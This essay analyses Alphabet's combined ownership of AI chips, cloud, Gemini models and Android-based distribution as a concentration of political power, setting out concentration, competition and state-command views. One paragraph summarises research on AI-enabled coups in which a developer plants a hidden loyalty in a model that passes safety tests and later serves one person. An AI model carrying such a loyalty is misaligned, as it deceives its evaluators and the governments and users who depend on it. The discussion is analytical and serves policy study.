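# Alphabet's combined control of AI chips, cloud, Gemini and Android as a concentration of power

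## What Alphabet owns and what counts as political capacity

Alphabet is the American holding company that owns Google. Most of its income comes from advertising, mainly on Google Search, and a growing share comes from renting out computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $127.58 billion, 25% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The company designs its own AI chips, runs one of the world's largest clouds and trains the Gemini models. It reaches billions of people through Search, the Android operating system, the Chrome browser, YouTube and the Workspace office programs.

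AI is made and delivered in stages, or layers: chips, cloud, models, and the products through which people use the models. Economists call owning successive stages vertical integration. A company that owns a major business at every layer is a full-stack company. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), used similar words in *I/O 2026*, his May speech to Google's developer conference, describing a "full-stack approach" that runs from custom chips through research and models to products. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, quotes Ben Kessler as saying that nobody else has all of it, though Kessler's firm sells Google Cloud services and he has a commercial interest in the claim. Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips and run large clouds, but neither supplies the operating system for most of the world's phones.

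Competition authorities have mostly examined these businesses one market at a time. Assessing power also requires examining whether owning all of them gives a single company ways to affect public life that no market share would reveal.

### The layers and their size

A tensor processing unit, or TPU, is an AI chip that Google designs and other companies manufacture. The eighth generation, new in 2026, has two versions: the TPU 8t for training, which produces a model, and the TPU 8i for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Pichai said in May that Google could spread training over more than a million TPUs at several sites. Its chips make Google one of the largest owners of AI computing power in the world. Thomas Kurian, who heads Google Cloud, told investors in October that TPUs had more than 100 significant customers. Haranas reports that Google now also installs TPU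 systems in customers' own data centres and supplies them to other providers.

Google's data centres hold these chips alongside Nvidia processors and ordinary servers. Google runs its own products there and rents capacity to businesses, public bodies and other AI developers through Google Cloud. Cloud revenue in the third quarter was $30.71 billion, 103% more than a year earlier and about 24% of Alphabet's total. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, puts Alphabet's revenue backlog, the value of contracts it has yet to fulfil, at $567.7 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that capital spending rose to $51.4 billion in the quarter from $24 billion a year before. This was more than the cash Alphabet's operations generated, so free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion.

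Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, develops Gemini, a family of models that answer questions, write code and generate images and video. A frontier model is one at or near the best general performance at the time. In *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, Rijo (2026) reports that Pichai called Gemini 4 Carbon, announced on 28 October, Google's strongest model, and that Google at first offered it only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. Outside developers build Gemini into their own software through programming interfaces (APIs). By October, this traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, where a token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word. The public uses Gemini most directly through the Gemini app, which is an assistant, an AI service that answers requests and, where allowed, acts inside other apps for the user. According to 9to5Google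 (2026), Google announced on 11 August 2026 that more than a billion people used the app each month. The figure was 400 million in May 2025.

The last layer is distribution, meaning the products, devices and contracts through which an AI service reaches its users. Google Search now shows AI Overviews, which are AI summaries above the results, and offers AI Mode, a conversational search page. Pichai (2026) said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had recently joined the two into one search experience. Android is the operating system on phones from Samsung and many other makers, and Google's *The Android Show* (2025) reported more than 3 billion active Android devices in over 190 countries. Google also has the Chrome browser, YouTube and Workspace, which covers Gmail, Docs, Drive and Calendar. It gives Workspace to individuals and sells it to organisations through its cloud business.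 Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) lists the five products with more than 3 billion users each: Search, Gmail, Android, Chrome and YouTube.

| Layer | Business or product | Latest size | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Alphabet | Revenue of $127.58 billion, up 25% | Third quarter 2026 | Xinhua |
| Chips | TPUs | More than 100 significant customers | October 2026 | Haranas |
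| Cloud | Google Cloud | Revenue of $30.71 billion, up 103% | Third quarter 2026 | Xinhua |
| Models | Gemini through Google's APIs | Nearly 32 billion tokens a minute | October 2026 | Rijo |
| Products | Gemini app | More than 1 billion monthly users | October 2026 | Rijo |
| Products | Google Search and other | Revenue of $63.35 billion, up 12% | Third quarter 2026 | Xinhua |
| Products | AI Overviews | More than 2.5 billion monthly users | May 2026 | Pichai |
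| Products | AI Mode | More than 1 billion monthly users | July 2026 | Pichai |
| Products | Android, Chrome and YouTube | More than 3 billion users each | May 2026 | Thurrott |
| Products | Workspace | Gmail more than 3 billion users, Drive and Calendar more than 1 billion each | May 2026 | Thurrott |

All the user counts are Google's own, and they overlap heavily, since one person with an Android phone may appear in every product row. Usage can also grow faster while revenue growth slows. Gerut reports that growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and that Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on the day of the results. Yet while investors worried about the search business, Pichai said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is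 Lifting Search'*, also reports Pichai's remark that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches.

### One question, from the phone to the chips and back

Suppose a voter with an Android phone types "What would the school funding measure change?" into the search bar on the home screen a week before a local election. Samsung may have built the phone, but Google develops Android, and the search bar sends the question to Google by default. Chrome's address bar would normally do the same.

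The phone sends the question over a mobile network to one of Google's data centres. Search runs on Google's own machines there, so the question passes through the cloud layer even though Google Cloud sells nothing. Software looks up the question in an index, Google's stored record of web pages, and ranks the pages that match. It also determines whether the question gets an AI Overview, in which case a Gemini model uses the question and material from the pages to generate a short summary with links.

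That step runs on the chips, where the speed and cost of inference limit how often Google can answer in this way. In July, Pichai credited engineering and hardware improvements for bringing the cost of an AI Mode response to its lowest level since launch. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October, is open to consumers only on paid plans, in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, according to Rijo. Two voters who put the same question to AI Mode may get their answers from different models.

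Google's software then assembles the page, with the summary at the top, followed by links and perhaps a campaign advertisement or a YouTube video of a debate. The voter can stop after reading the summary, ask a follow-up question in AI Mode, or open the video, where Ask YouTube uses Gemini to answer questions about its content. More than 140 million people used Ask YouTube in June 2026.

Outside manufacturers made the chips, a phone company carried the signal, and a newspaper or an election office wrote the pages that the summary draws on. But Google chose how to rank those pages, whether to summarise them, which model to use and where the summary would appear on the screen. In May, Google also introduced Gemini Spark, an agent that runs around the clock on machines in Google Cloud and carries out tasks for its user, starting with Google's own tools. A voter could ask such an agent to explain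 the measure and also to request a postal ballot.

### Market power and political capacity

Market power is the ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing customers' business. Political capacity is the ability to affect what citizens know, what they can do or what governments decide, whether or not anyone uses that ability.

The voter's results page shows the difference. The campaign that advertises there pays Google for each click, and the average price of a click on Google's search and other properties rose 4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's report on Alphabet's quarterly filing. A competition economist would want to know why. Advertisers may have nowhere else to go, or the clicks may have become more valuable to them. That inquiry concerns prices and alternatives, and its answer doesn't change what the voter learns about the school measure.

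Now suppose that the price of a click stays put and Google changes how AI Overviews treat ballot measures, so that the summary opens with the cost to taxpayers where it used to open with the benefit to schools. Google's share of searches is the same the day after as the day before. No rival has lost a customer, no advertiser pays more, and most users would not notice. But everyone who asks about the measure and stops at the summary now starts from a different fact. A regulator who watched only market shares would see nothing happen. (The example is invented, and carries no suggestion that Google has done this.)

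Market power and political capacity often go together, since a search engine that nobody used would have little of either. But they can also differ, as they do with AI assistants. Figures from Comscore, an audience measurement firm, cited by Rijo, put Gemini's share of US prompts across seven assistants at 30% in June 2026, against 50% for ChatGPT. Alphabet is hardly a monopolist in this market, but it still decides how its assistant handles contested questions for more than a billion people a month. *Position* (2026), a paper which argues that research on aligning AI is also producing tools for censors, says that across the industry a few model providers decide the values and limits of the models available to users everywhere. On that account, four or five strong competitors could each have little market power but together hold considerable political capacity.

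### Structural power and platform power

The definition of political capacity includes the ability to affect both what citizens know and what governments decide. Political scientists distinguish two ways to influence those decisions without lobbying.

The older idea is structural power. Governments depend on private investment for jobs, tax revenue and growth, so they hesitate over measures that might send it elsewhere, even when no company has made a threat. Alphabet's planned investment is large enough to give it this kind of power, and a region that hopes for one of its data centres has a reason to accommodate it. According to Gerut, Alphabet expects capital spending of $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. Rijo reports that its quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion in purchase commitments. Leases on data centres and energy supply that have not yet started add $130.5 billion.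 Alphabet also provides $98.5 billion in guarantees and similar support for data centres and power equipment that belong to other companies.

These sums overstate the leverage somewhat. The purchase commitments include video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity, and much of that money does not make any particular government dependent on Alphabet. The influence should be greatest before construction starts, and over governments competing for the same project, because a company can still take a planned data centre to another country. It cannot easily move a finished one, and a signed lease binds Alphabet as well as the landlord.

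In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2020) attribute platform power to companies of economic scale that set the terms on which large numbers of consumers get goods, services and information. They argue that policymakers defer to such companies mainly because people who rely on a service side with it when a new rule seems to put it at risk. They consider lobbying, campaign money and the threat of disinvestment less important. A legislator who expects many complaints from constituents may soften the rule or leave it alone.

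Google has tried to call on this support. Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, described in an interview with Thelen how Google used its services, including its search pages, to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. But platform power is harder to measure than structural power, because the number of users is weak evidence of their loyalty. Someone who searches with Google only because it was the default on their phone might not write to a member of parliament to defend the company.

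Alphabet's structural power, such as its ability to offer or withhold construction, comes mostly from its chips and data centres. Its platform power, including its ability to mobilise users, comes mostly from Search, Android and YouTube. A company that only built data centres or only ran a popular app would have little of the other kind of power.

"Structural power" also has a wider meaning, which goes back to the political economist Susan Strange. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies it to AI, defining it as the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others act, through finance, infrastructure, standards and cloud platforms, among other things. Almost everything Alphabet owns would qualify, so this meaning is of little use for distinguishing one source of influence from another. From here on, the term is used in its narrower sense of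 dependence on a firm's investment.

### Holding a capacity, using it, and using it without being stopped

Arguments about Alphabet's power often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the company has a capacity, that it has used it, and that it could use that capacity without anyone stopping it.

In Australia, it is fairly easy to check whether Google had political capacity, used it, and got its way. Google had the capacity because its services reached most of the country, and it used that capacity to campaign against the news law. It did not get its way entirely, since parliament passed the law in February 2021 with late amendments. The vote is evidence against the claim that Google can dictate to governments, but Google may still have influenced the amendments.

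Google has the technical capacity to make the hypothetical change to the ballot summaries, as the path of the voter's question shows. Showing that Google had used that capacity would require records of an instruction, or tests that found a consistent slant and ruled out ordinary error. Whether Google could make the change unhindered depends on employees, who might refuse or talk to the press; users, who might leave; courts and regulators, which have the authority to intervene; and the founders, whose special shares carry extra votes.

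Outsiders can also influence how a company uses its control over information. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) warns that such control, when concentrated, can be abused even when the owners behave accountably, because others, including autocratic governments, can pressure them. Any company that wants access to the Chinese market must follow China's censorship laws, and *Position* reports that Google, like other large technology companies, once gave in and censored its search results. Google had the capacity to censor and used it to hide what a government chose.

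## Three views of what the combination amounts to

People can interpret Google's censorship of its search results for China in more than one way. A critic could say that a single search engine was able to hide a great deal of information from a large number of people. Someone who studies state power would answer that Beijing chose what to hide, and a defender of Google would point out that other companies accepted the same terms to enter the Chinese market.

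Arguments about Alphabet as a whole divide along similar lines. On the concentration view, owning every layer gives the company a kind of power that ordinary large firms lack. On the competition view, Alphabet grew because it makes good products, and strong rivals keep it in check. On the command view, Alphabet's capacities are real, but governments control them. Much of the American debate takes place in court papers from the US government's case against Google over search, which is now on appeal. Lawyers and scholars wrote those papers for judges who must rule on competition, so they seldom spell out what their claims mean for politics.

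### The concentration view

Asad Ramzanali directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator and used to be chief of staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Joel Thayer heads the Digital Progress Institute and is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute. They filed a joint brief in the appeal in August 2026. Writing for general readers in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Ramzanali and Thayer make a case with these steps:

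1. Google's search monopoly, which a US court found it had maintained illegally, brought it money, computing power and data that rivals could not match.
2. Google used all three to build its AI.
3. It can place that AI in products that billions of people already use, while OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing comparable.
4. It invests in rival AI companies and sells them computing power, so it gains even if one of them wins.
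5. Therefore competition from new AI companies will not undo Google's power, and the courts should break the company up.

A bipartisan court brief traces Google's investment in AI, according to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy* (2026). Google started a team in 2011 to work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. It bought the start-up DNNresearch for $44 million in 2013 and DeepMind for $650 million in 2014. In 2017 eight of its employees published the transformer, the design that current language models still use.

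Search advertising clearly paid for most of this, but it is harder to tell how much of the money came from breaking the law. According to Google's *Appellant-Cross-Appellee’s Initial Principal Brief* (2026), the company handled 80% of US searches in 2009, before any of the conduct at issue. Some of the profit would have come without that conduct. That matters a good deal to a court choosing a remedy, but less to anyone assessing Alphabet's power, because the laboratory and the data centres exist either way.

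The claim about distribution rests on Google's response to ChatGPT, which took the company by surprise when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Google put AI Overviews at the top of its search results, where people saw them without having to choose an assistant. Ramzanali and Thayer cite an estimate that 43% of Google searches returned an AI Overview in May 2026. PPC Land cautions that another firm, Adthena, found them on only 18% of US searches a month later, and that nobody has reconciled the two methods. Even at the lower figure, AI Overviews reach a very large audience, and most of those people didn't ask for the feature.

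The same history contains the best evidence against the argument. In 2022 Google had the money, the data and years of research, but OpenAI, which had no phone, browser or search engine, reached the public first. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, five days before Google announced that Gemini had done so. Ramzanali and Thayer concede that the contest looks competitive today, but they argue that distribution explains much of how Gemini caught up and could put it ahead of its rivals.

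Their most original point is that Google profits even if a rival to Gemini wins, by supplying the rival with capital and computing power. Google is among the largest investors in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, and OpenAI now rents from Google Cloud too. The argument is persuasive about money but weaker about political capacity. If most people moved from Google Search to ChatGPT, Google would collect rent from OpenAI but would no longer decide how those people's questions were answered, unless its position as a supplier also gave it influence over OpenAI's conduct.

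The American Economic Liberties Project, a research and advocacy group that favours strict enforcement of competition law, argues in its *Amicus Brief* (2026) that Google supports its AI products with its search index and with the payments that made its search engine the default. On this account, the search monopoly lets Google limit competition in AI, and AI has not weakened the monopoly. The group's *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) gives the example of Apple, which agreed to pay $1 billion for Gemini to power Siri, while Google pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year for its place in search. The group infers that Google is in effect subsidising Apple's use of its AI. The sums are compatible with that reading but do not prove it, because Google was paying Apple for search long before Gemini existed.

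All of these writers are concerned mainly with markets. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from political power. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. The paper argues that AI systems more capable than people could remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only them. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which would pass its safety tests and then serve one person's interests once an army or a ministry relied on it. A few insiders could also keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

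Most of this applies to any developer at the frontier. Every leading developer has exclusive access to a powerful model between the end of training and the launch. Google's decision to offer Gemini 4 Carbon at first only to selected cybersecurity defenders is a mild and defensible example. The other layers add independence from outside suppliers. A laboratory that rents its computers has a supplier that might notice a surge in use or could cut off the service, whereas insiders at Alphabet would be using Alphabet's own machines.

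Hidden loyalties, too, require only a model that others trust. Anthropic or OpenAI could in principle plant one in a model that thousands of businesses and agencies use through an API. Alphabet could spread one further, because Gemini also reaches users through Android, Chrome and Workspace, often without their separately choosing it. Replacing loyal people with loyal machines is mainly a danger inside governments and armies, whichever company supplies the machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which counts against letting one company run a state's phones, office software and AI together. Their argument is about what future systems would make possible and does not depend on any company having tried any of this.

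### The competition view

Google's executives and lawyers supply most of the opposing case, and some judges and scholars accept parts of it:

1. People use Google's products, and companies such as Apple select them, because they are better.
2. Designing chips, running data centres and training models in one company makes those products cheaper and better.
3. Generative AI has produced strong, well-funded rivals, and no developer stays ahead for long.
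4. Anyone who dislikes what Google offers can switch to one of them.
5. Therefore the combination is a reward for competing well and remains exposed to competition, and the law should correct particular abuses without dismantling the company.

In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) gives the company's position that people use Google because they want to, not because they are forced to. In its appeal brief, Google relies on the decisions of Apple and Mozilla, which make the Safari and Firefox browsers. Each wanted a single default search engine and chose Google. Apple thought Microsoft's alternative was inferior and earned too little from advertising.

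Apple received a share of Google's advertising revenue, as the brief acknowledges, so it had a reason to choose Google apart from the quality of the results. iPhone buyers took no part in the decision. Apple's preference is therefore good evidence that Google was the better commercial partner, but weaker evidence of what users would have picked.

The claim that integration lowers costs has a respectable history in economics. Joseph Spengler gave the standard explanation in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950). When one company with market power supplies another, each adds its own profit margin. For example, say customers will buy 100 minus p units of a service at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to produce. A single company earns most by charging $60, and it sells 40 units. If the company is split into a supplier and a retailer, the supplier does best by charging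 the retailer $60, the retailer does best by charging the public $80, and customers buy only 20 units. The two companies together earn $1,200, compared with $1,600 for the single company, so integration leaves both customers and owners better off.

Spengler's example readily applies to AI chips, since estimates in the brief by Ramzanali and Thayer give Nvidia between 80% and more than 90% of the market. A developer that buys Nvidia's chips pays Nvidia's margin. Google avoids that margin when it uses TPUs, although it still has to pay the companies that manufacture them. The same saving could also support the concentration view, because a rival with an equally good model but no chips of its own has higher costs and may give up for that reason alone. Spengler's example concerns what customers pay and doesn't address what happens to competitors.

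Outside scholars have defended Google on related grounds. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* cautioned the trial court against punishing success and against remedies that went beyond the harm the government had proved. Its *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) supports Google again on appeal. The scholars' caution is about how far courts should go, a narrower question than whether one company should own so many layers. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* comes closer to a general defence. It argues that court-ordered data sharing would help companies build traditional search engines, but that no firm is now likely to build one.

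The most useful evidence about AI rivals comes from Judge Amit Mehta, who found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. No witness in that trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness in the remedies phase did. Mehta wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that generative AI had changed the course of the case.

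Mehta found the market for generative AI highly competitive. DeepSeek and Grok had reached the top ten models within months of appearing. Capital was plentiful, and OpenAI alone had just raised $40 billion. The leading developers kept overtaking one another, and Google's models had no distinct advantage in accuracy or other technical measures. Google estimated in March 2025 that its Gemini app handled about 140 million queries a day, against 1.2 billion for ChatGPT and more than 200 million for Meta AI. Some of the testimony came from Google staff, who had an interest in describing the market as competitive, but an OpenAI executive agreed that it was very competitive.

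These findings affected the outcome. Mehta declined to forbid Google's payments for placement, partly because the money flowing into AI gave him "hope" that Google would not outbid better products. The American Economic Liberties Project quotes that word against him. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) attributes Google's escape from a break-up to the same reasoning about AI. Mehta also reasoned that Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints, and that a ban on payments would hurt the phone and browser companies that receive them.

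Mehta's rulings support the competition view only in part. He held that Google was a monopolist and that its contracts had frozen the search market for years. He noted that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines, and that AI Overviews had raised the number of US searches by 1.5% to 2%, which may have strengthened Google's position. He also barred exclusive contracts for the Gemini app because he did not want dominance in search to carry over into AI. According to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*, he said he was prepared to reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover.

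Ramzanali and Thayer object that he was looking at the wrong market. They borrow the Federal Trade Commission's comparison to a town's only supermarket, which gains competitors in pet food when it starts selling it but is still the only place to buy groceries. Whether the comparison fits depends on how far chatbots can do a search engine's job. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Pichai says Google's total searches have kept growing. Both can be true if people are asking more questions overall and spreading them across more services.

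Gemini's growth since the ruling has not settled the dispute either. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024 and Gemini 7%. Comscore put them at 50% and 30% in June 2026. The two methods may differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but its direction is clear. The American Economic Liberties Project sees Gemini's rise as a sign that Google is capturing another market. A defender of Google could reply that Google is a challenger that has broken into a market OpenAI used to dominate.

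The remaining premise, that people can switch, connects the competition view to politics. MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* quotes Google as saying, in response to the ruling, that "people can easily choose the services they want". If so, a company that slanted its answers would lose its audience. The ability to switch protects people well against faults they notice, such as slow results or too many advertisements, but much less well against a summary of a ballot measure that leaves something out, because the reader has no reason to suspect the omission.

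### The command view

Both of these accounts put Google at the centre and leave governments to decide how to regulate it. Political scientists who study economic networks reverse the relationship. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that states can turn private networks into instruments of coercion. Applied to Alphabet, their theory gives this argument:

1. Networks that cross borders tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses.
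2. Companies build these hubs for profit, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it for its own ends.
3. The government can watch what passes through the hub, or stop an adversary from using it.
4. Alphabet runs hubs of this kind, and it is an American company.
5. Therefore the capacities that Alphabet appears to hold belong, when it matters most, to the US government, as far as American law and institutions allow officials to use them.

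Farrell and Newman use the term "panopticon effect" for watching others through a hub, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate. The "chokepoint effect" is their term for cutting someone off from the hub. Their clearest example of both is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s to replace slow and insecure telegrams. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and a bank that lost access had no comparable alternative.

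SWIFT's members created the cooperative for convenience, not as a tool of foreign policy, but it came to help the United States and the European Union monitor payments and isolate Iran. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused for most of the decade, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT, which found it hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and with its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, banned financial messaging services to listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them.

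The internet has followed part of the same path. Farrell and Newman name Google among the American companies through which a huge share of the world's data passes, and they describe its hold on data as nearly impregnable. Under the PRISM programme, American agencies could compel technology companies to produce records about foreigners. Without Google's knowledge, the agencies also tapped the connections it used to reconcile its data between countries. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, described the American advantage as "a home game for us."

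This complicates the view that Google holds the power. Google had collected the information and built the network, yet a state agency could use both without asking. Alphabet's ownership of several layers may even make the state's task easier. If separate companies held a person's email, location and conversations with an assistant, a government would have to approach each company, and any of them might resist or alert the public. With Alphabet, one demand to its legal department could cover all three.

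But the United States did not use the internet as a chokepoint the way it had used SWIFT. Farrell and Newman say this was because successive administrations believed that an open internet full of American companies served the country's interests, and because officials lacked the legal means to make those companies exclude other businesses or people. The Treasury had an office with the authority to enforce financial sanctions, but nothing equivalent existed for search engines or online shops. A government therefore needs both legal authority over a hub and laws and agencies suited to using it, and those laws and agencies can change, as they did after 2001.

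The theory is better at explaining how governments obtain information or block access than how they might influence what a company tells its users. A subpoena can produce a person's search history but can't make an AI Overview favour one side of an argument. None of the cases in the 2019 article involve a government rewriting what a hub shows people. China did obtain censored search results from Google, but it had no authority over Google's American operations and relied instead on the company's wish to enter its market. Farrell and Newman treat such leverage as market power, which any country with enough customers can exercise.

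Commands also lead states that feel exposed to look for alternatives. China kept the large American platforms out and developed its own. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and threatened new sanctions, German politicians began to discuss a European payment system beyond Washington's reach. If foreign governments came to see Google's cloud or Gemini as an arm of the American state, some would buy elsewhere, and the hub would become less useful. This gives Washington a reason for restraint and Alphabet a reason to resist in public, even if it has to comply in private.

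A small difference in how "actor" is defined can bring this view close to the first one. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes an "actor" exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. In Farrell and Newman's theory, the actor is a state with authority over the hub. Under Drezner's wording, it could be the company that owns the hub, bargaining on its own account with customers, rivals or governments, much as Google did when it used its services to campaign against the Australian news law.

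### Where the views part

These views are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Alphabet could have unusual power over the public and still have to obey an American court. It could also face strong competition in AI while remaining the most convenient place for a government to look for information. The views differ mainly on a few questions of fact.

The concentration and competition views disagree about whether the layers reinforce each other. On the concentration view, cheap chips, a large cloud and popular products together give Gemini a bigger advantage than any of them would alone. The competition view can accept that integration saves money, but it expects a specialist to keep up by buying or renting what it lacks. OpenAI and Anthropic are test cases, since both train leading models without owning a phone operating system or a search engine. If they can keep doing so for years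 at a cost similar to Alphabet's, owning every layer matters less than critics fear.

A rival can keep pace with Google while relying on Google's machines, so its dependence on Alphabet is a separate matter. The size of a contract does not show which side has more leverage. A customer that could move its work to Amazon or Microsoft within weeks has little to fear from Alphabet, which may need its revenue, but one that would lose a year by moving has to consider how Alphabet might react to what it does. The argument that Google wins either way shows that Alphabet has power over its rivals only if they are in something like that second position.

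The views also make different assumptions about ordinary people. Google's defence assumes that people notice when a default, an answer or a use of their data harms them, and that they act on it. Critics assume that most people keep their phone's defaults and read only the summary. Each assumption may hold for some products and not others, and someone who readily switches assistants may still believe what an assistant says about an election. The command view depends less on these assumptions when it comes to surveillance, because a government can read a person's messages whether or not the service has changed the person's mind.

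Finally, the views differ on who can give Alphabet orders or stop it from acting. If governments command these capacities, they should usually prevail when they and the company disagree, and the company's owners should have little room to refuse. If the concentration view is right, Alphabet should be able to delay, weaken or escape demands that a smaller firm would have to meet. Cases in which both sides wanted the same thing do little to show which view is right. SWIFT, by contrast, refused for years to give the US Treasury its records, and handed them over only after a terrorist attack and subpoenas.

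## Whether chips, cloud and models strengthen one another

Google's managers and its critics largely agree on how Alphabet's chips, cloud and models are supposed to help one another. Engineers who know what the next Gemini model will need can design a chip for it. The chip makes each computation cheaper, so Google can train larger models and answer more questions for the same money. Cloud customers use the same chips and help pay for the next design. Google's own products need so many chips that the company can order in bulk without worrying about finding buyers. Better models then bring in more users and customers, and the process repeats.

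Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, gave a short version of this argument on the second-quarter earnings call in July 2026. She said that the full-stack approach brings efficiencies that let Google deliver more computing power, according to the English text of Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). If every step works as described, a developer that only makes models should fall further behind with each generation of chips, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

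### A chip designed around the models

Most of the work in training or running a language model is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor spends much of its time and energy fetching those numbers from memory. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids by the usual method takes a billion multiplications but starts from only two million numbers, so a chip can use each number a thousand times after fetching it. A TPU takes advantage of this with thousands of small multipliers arranged in a grid. Numbers enter at the edges and pass from one multiplier to the next, so the chip needs to access memory far less often. The design is fast at matrix multiplication but poor at most other work.

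Google put the first TPU into its data centres in 2015, and it could only run finished models. The second generation, in 2017, could also train them, and later generations linked thousands of chips into a single machine. In the eighth generation, which Google presented in April 2026, training and running models each have their own chip. Training keeps a huge number of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging results, so the TPU 8t needs raw speed and a fast network. A model answering a question produces one token at a time and must read its stored numbers from memory at every step, so short delays matter more than peak speed for the TPU 8i.

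TechInsights' *Google Cloud Next '26* (2026), a short analysis from a semiconductor research firm, describes Google's AI chips as part of a larger system. Google connects them with its own low-delay networks and pairs them with its Axion general-purpose processors. It also designed its storage to save a training run's progress quickly and to shorten the wait for the first word of an answer. In TechInsights' view, Google cared more about keeping the chips busy and moving data efficiently than about reaching the highest theoretical speed.

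This evidence makes it likely that Google's chip designers listened to the people who build its models, but it does not show that Gemini gains more from TPUs than other models do. Testing that would require running Gemini and a rival's model on both TPUs and Nvidia's chips and comparing the gains. Outsiders can't easily do this because Google does not publish Gemini's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

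Public evidence counts partly against a special advantage for Gemini. Anthropic also runs its Claude models on TPUs. Pichai told investors in July that Google's software lets customers move their work between TPUs and Nvidia's processors, and that customers can use Google's Virgo network to join a million AI chips at several sites into one machine. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Google Cloud's Thomas Kurian wants TPUs to become general-purpose infrastructure for customers such as the investment firm Citadel and the US Department of Energy. A chip that suits all of these users is probably very good, but Google is then selling much of the advantage to others, while keeping early knowledge of the design and first claim on the supply.

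### What a computation costs Google

A proper test of the cost advantage would compare the full cost of the same work on TPUs and on the best alternative, including electricity, networking and idle time. Google has not published one. Pichai was comparing Google with its own past when he said an AI Mode response had never been cheaper. So was Kurian, as Haranas reports it, when he claimed gains in price and performance for the new TPUs on the October call. Google claims a 30% advantage per dollar over competing products for its latest Axion processor, but that chip works alongside the TPU and does not replace it. When an analyst asked about profit margins on TPUs, Ashkenazi said Alphabet does not disclose margins for individual products.

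Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that TPU systems sell for about $35 billion per gigawatt of electrical capacity and that Google's operating margin on them is a little over 30%. Google's own cost would then be around $24 billion. An outside buyer pays the other $11 billion as Google's margin. Google avoids that margin when it installs the same systems in its own data centres, as in Joseph Spengler's argument for vertical integration. These estimates suggest a substantial saving, though they come from an outside firm, and a rival developer would also want to compare TPU prices with Nvidia's.

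A low production cost does not necessarily make computing cheap for Gemini. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour on a TPU costs Google $1 and that a cloud customer would pay $2 for it. If Google has chips to spare, Gemini can use the hour for $1, while a rival has to rent it for $2. If every chip already has a paying customer, using the hour for Gemini means turning down $2, so Gemini's real cost is the same as the rival's. Ashkenazi said in July that demand had exceeded supply for several consecutive quarters. Under those conditions, the low production cost increases Alphabet's profit, but it gives Gemini a price advantage only if management forgoes cloud sales.

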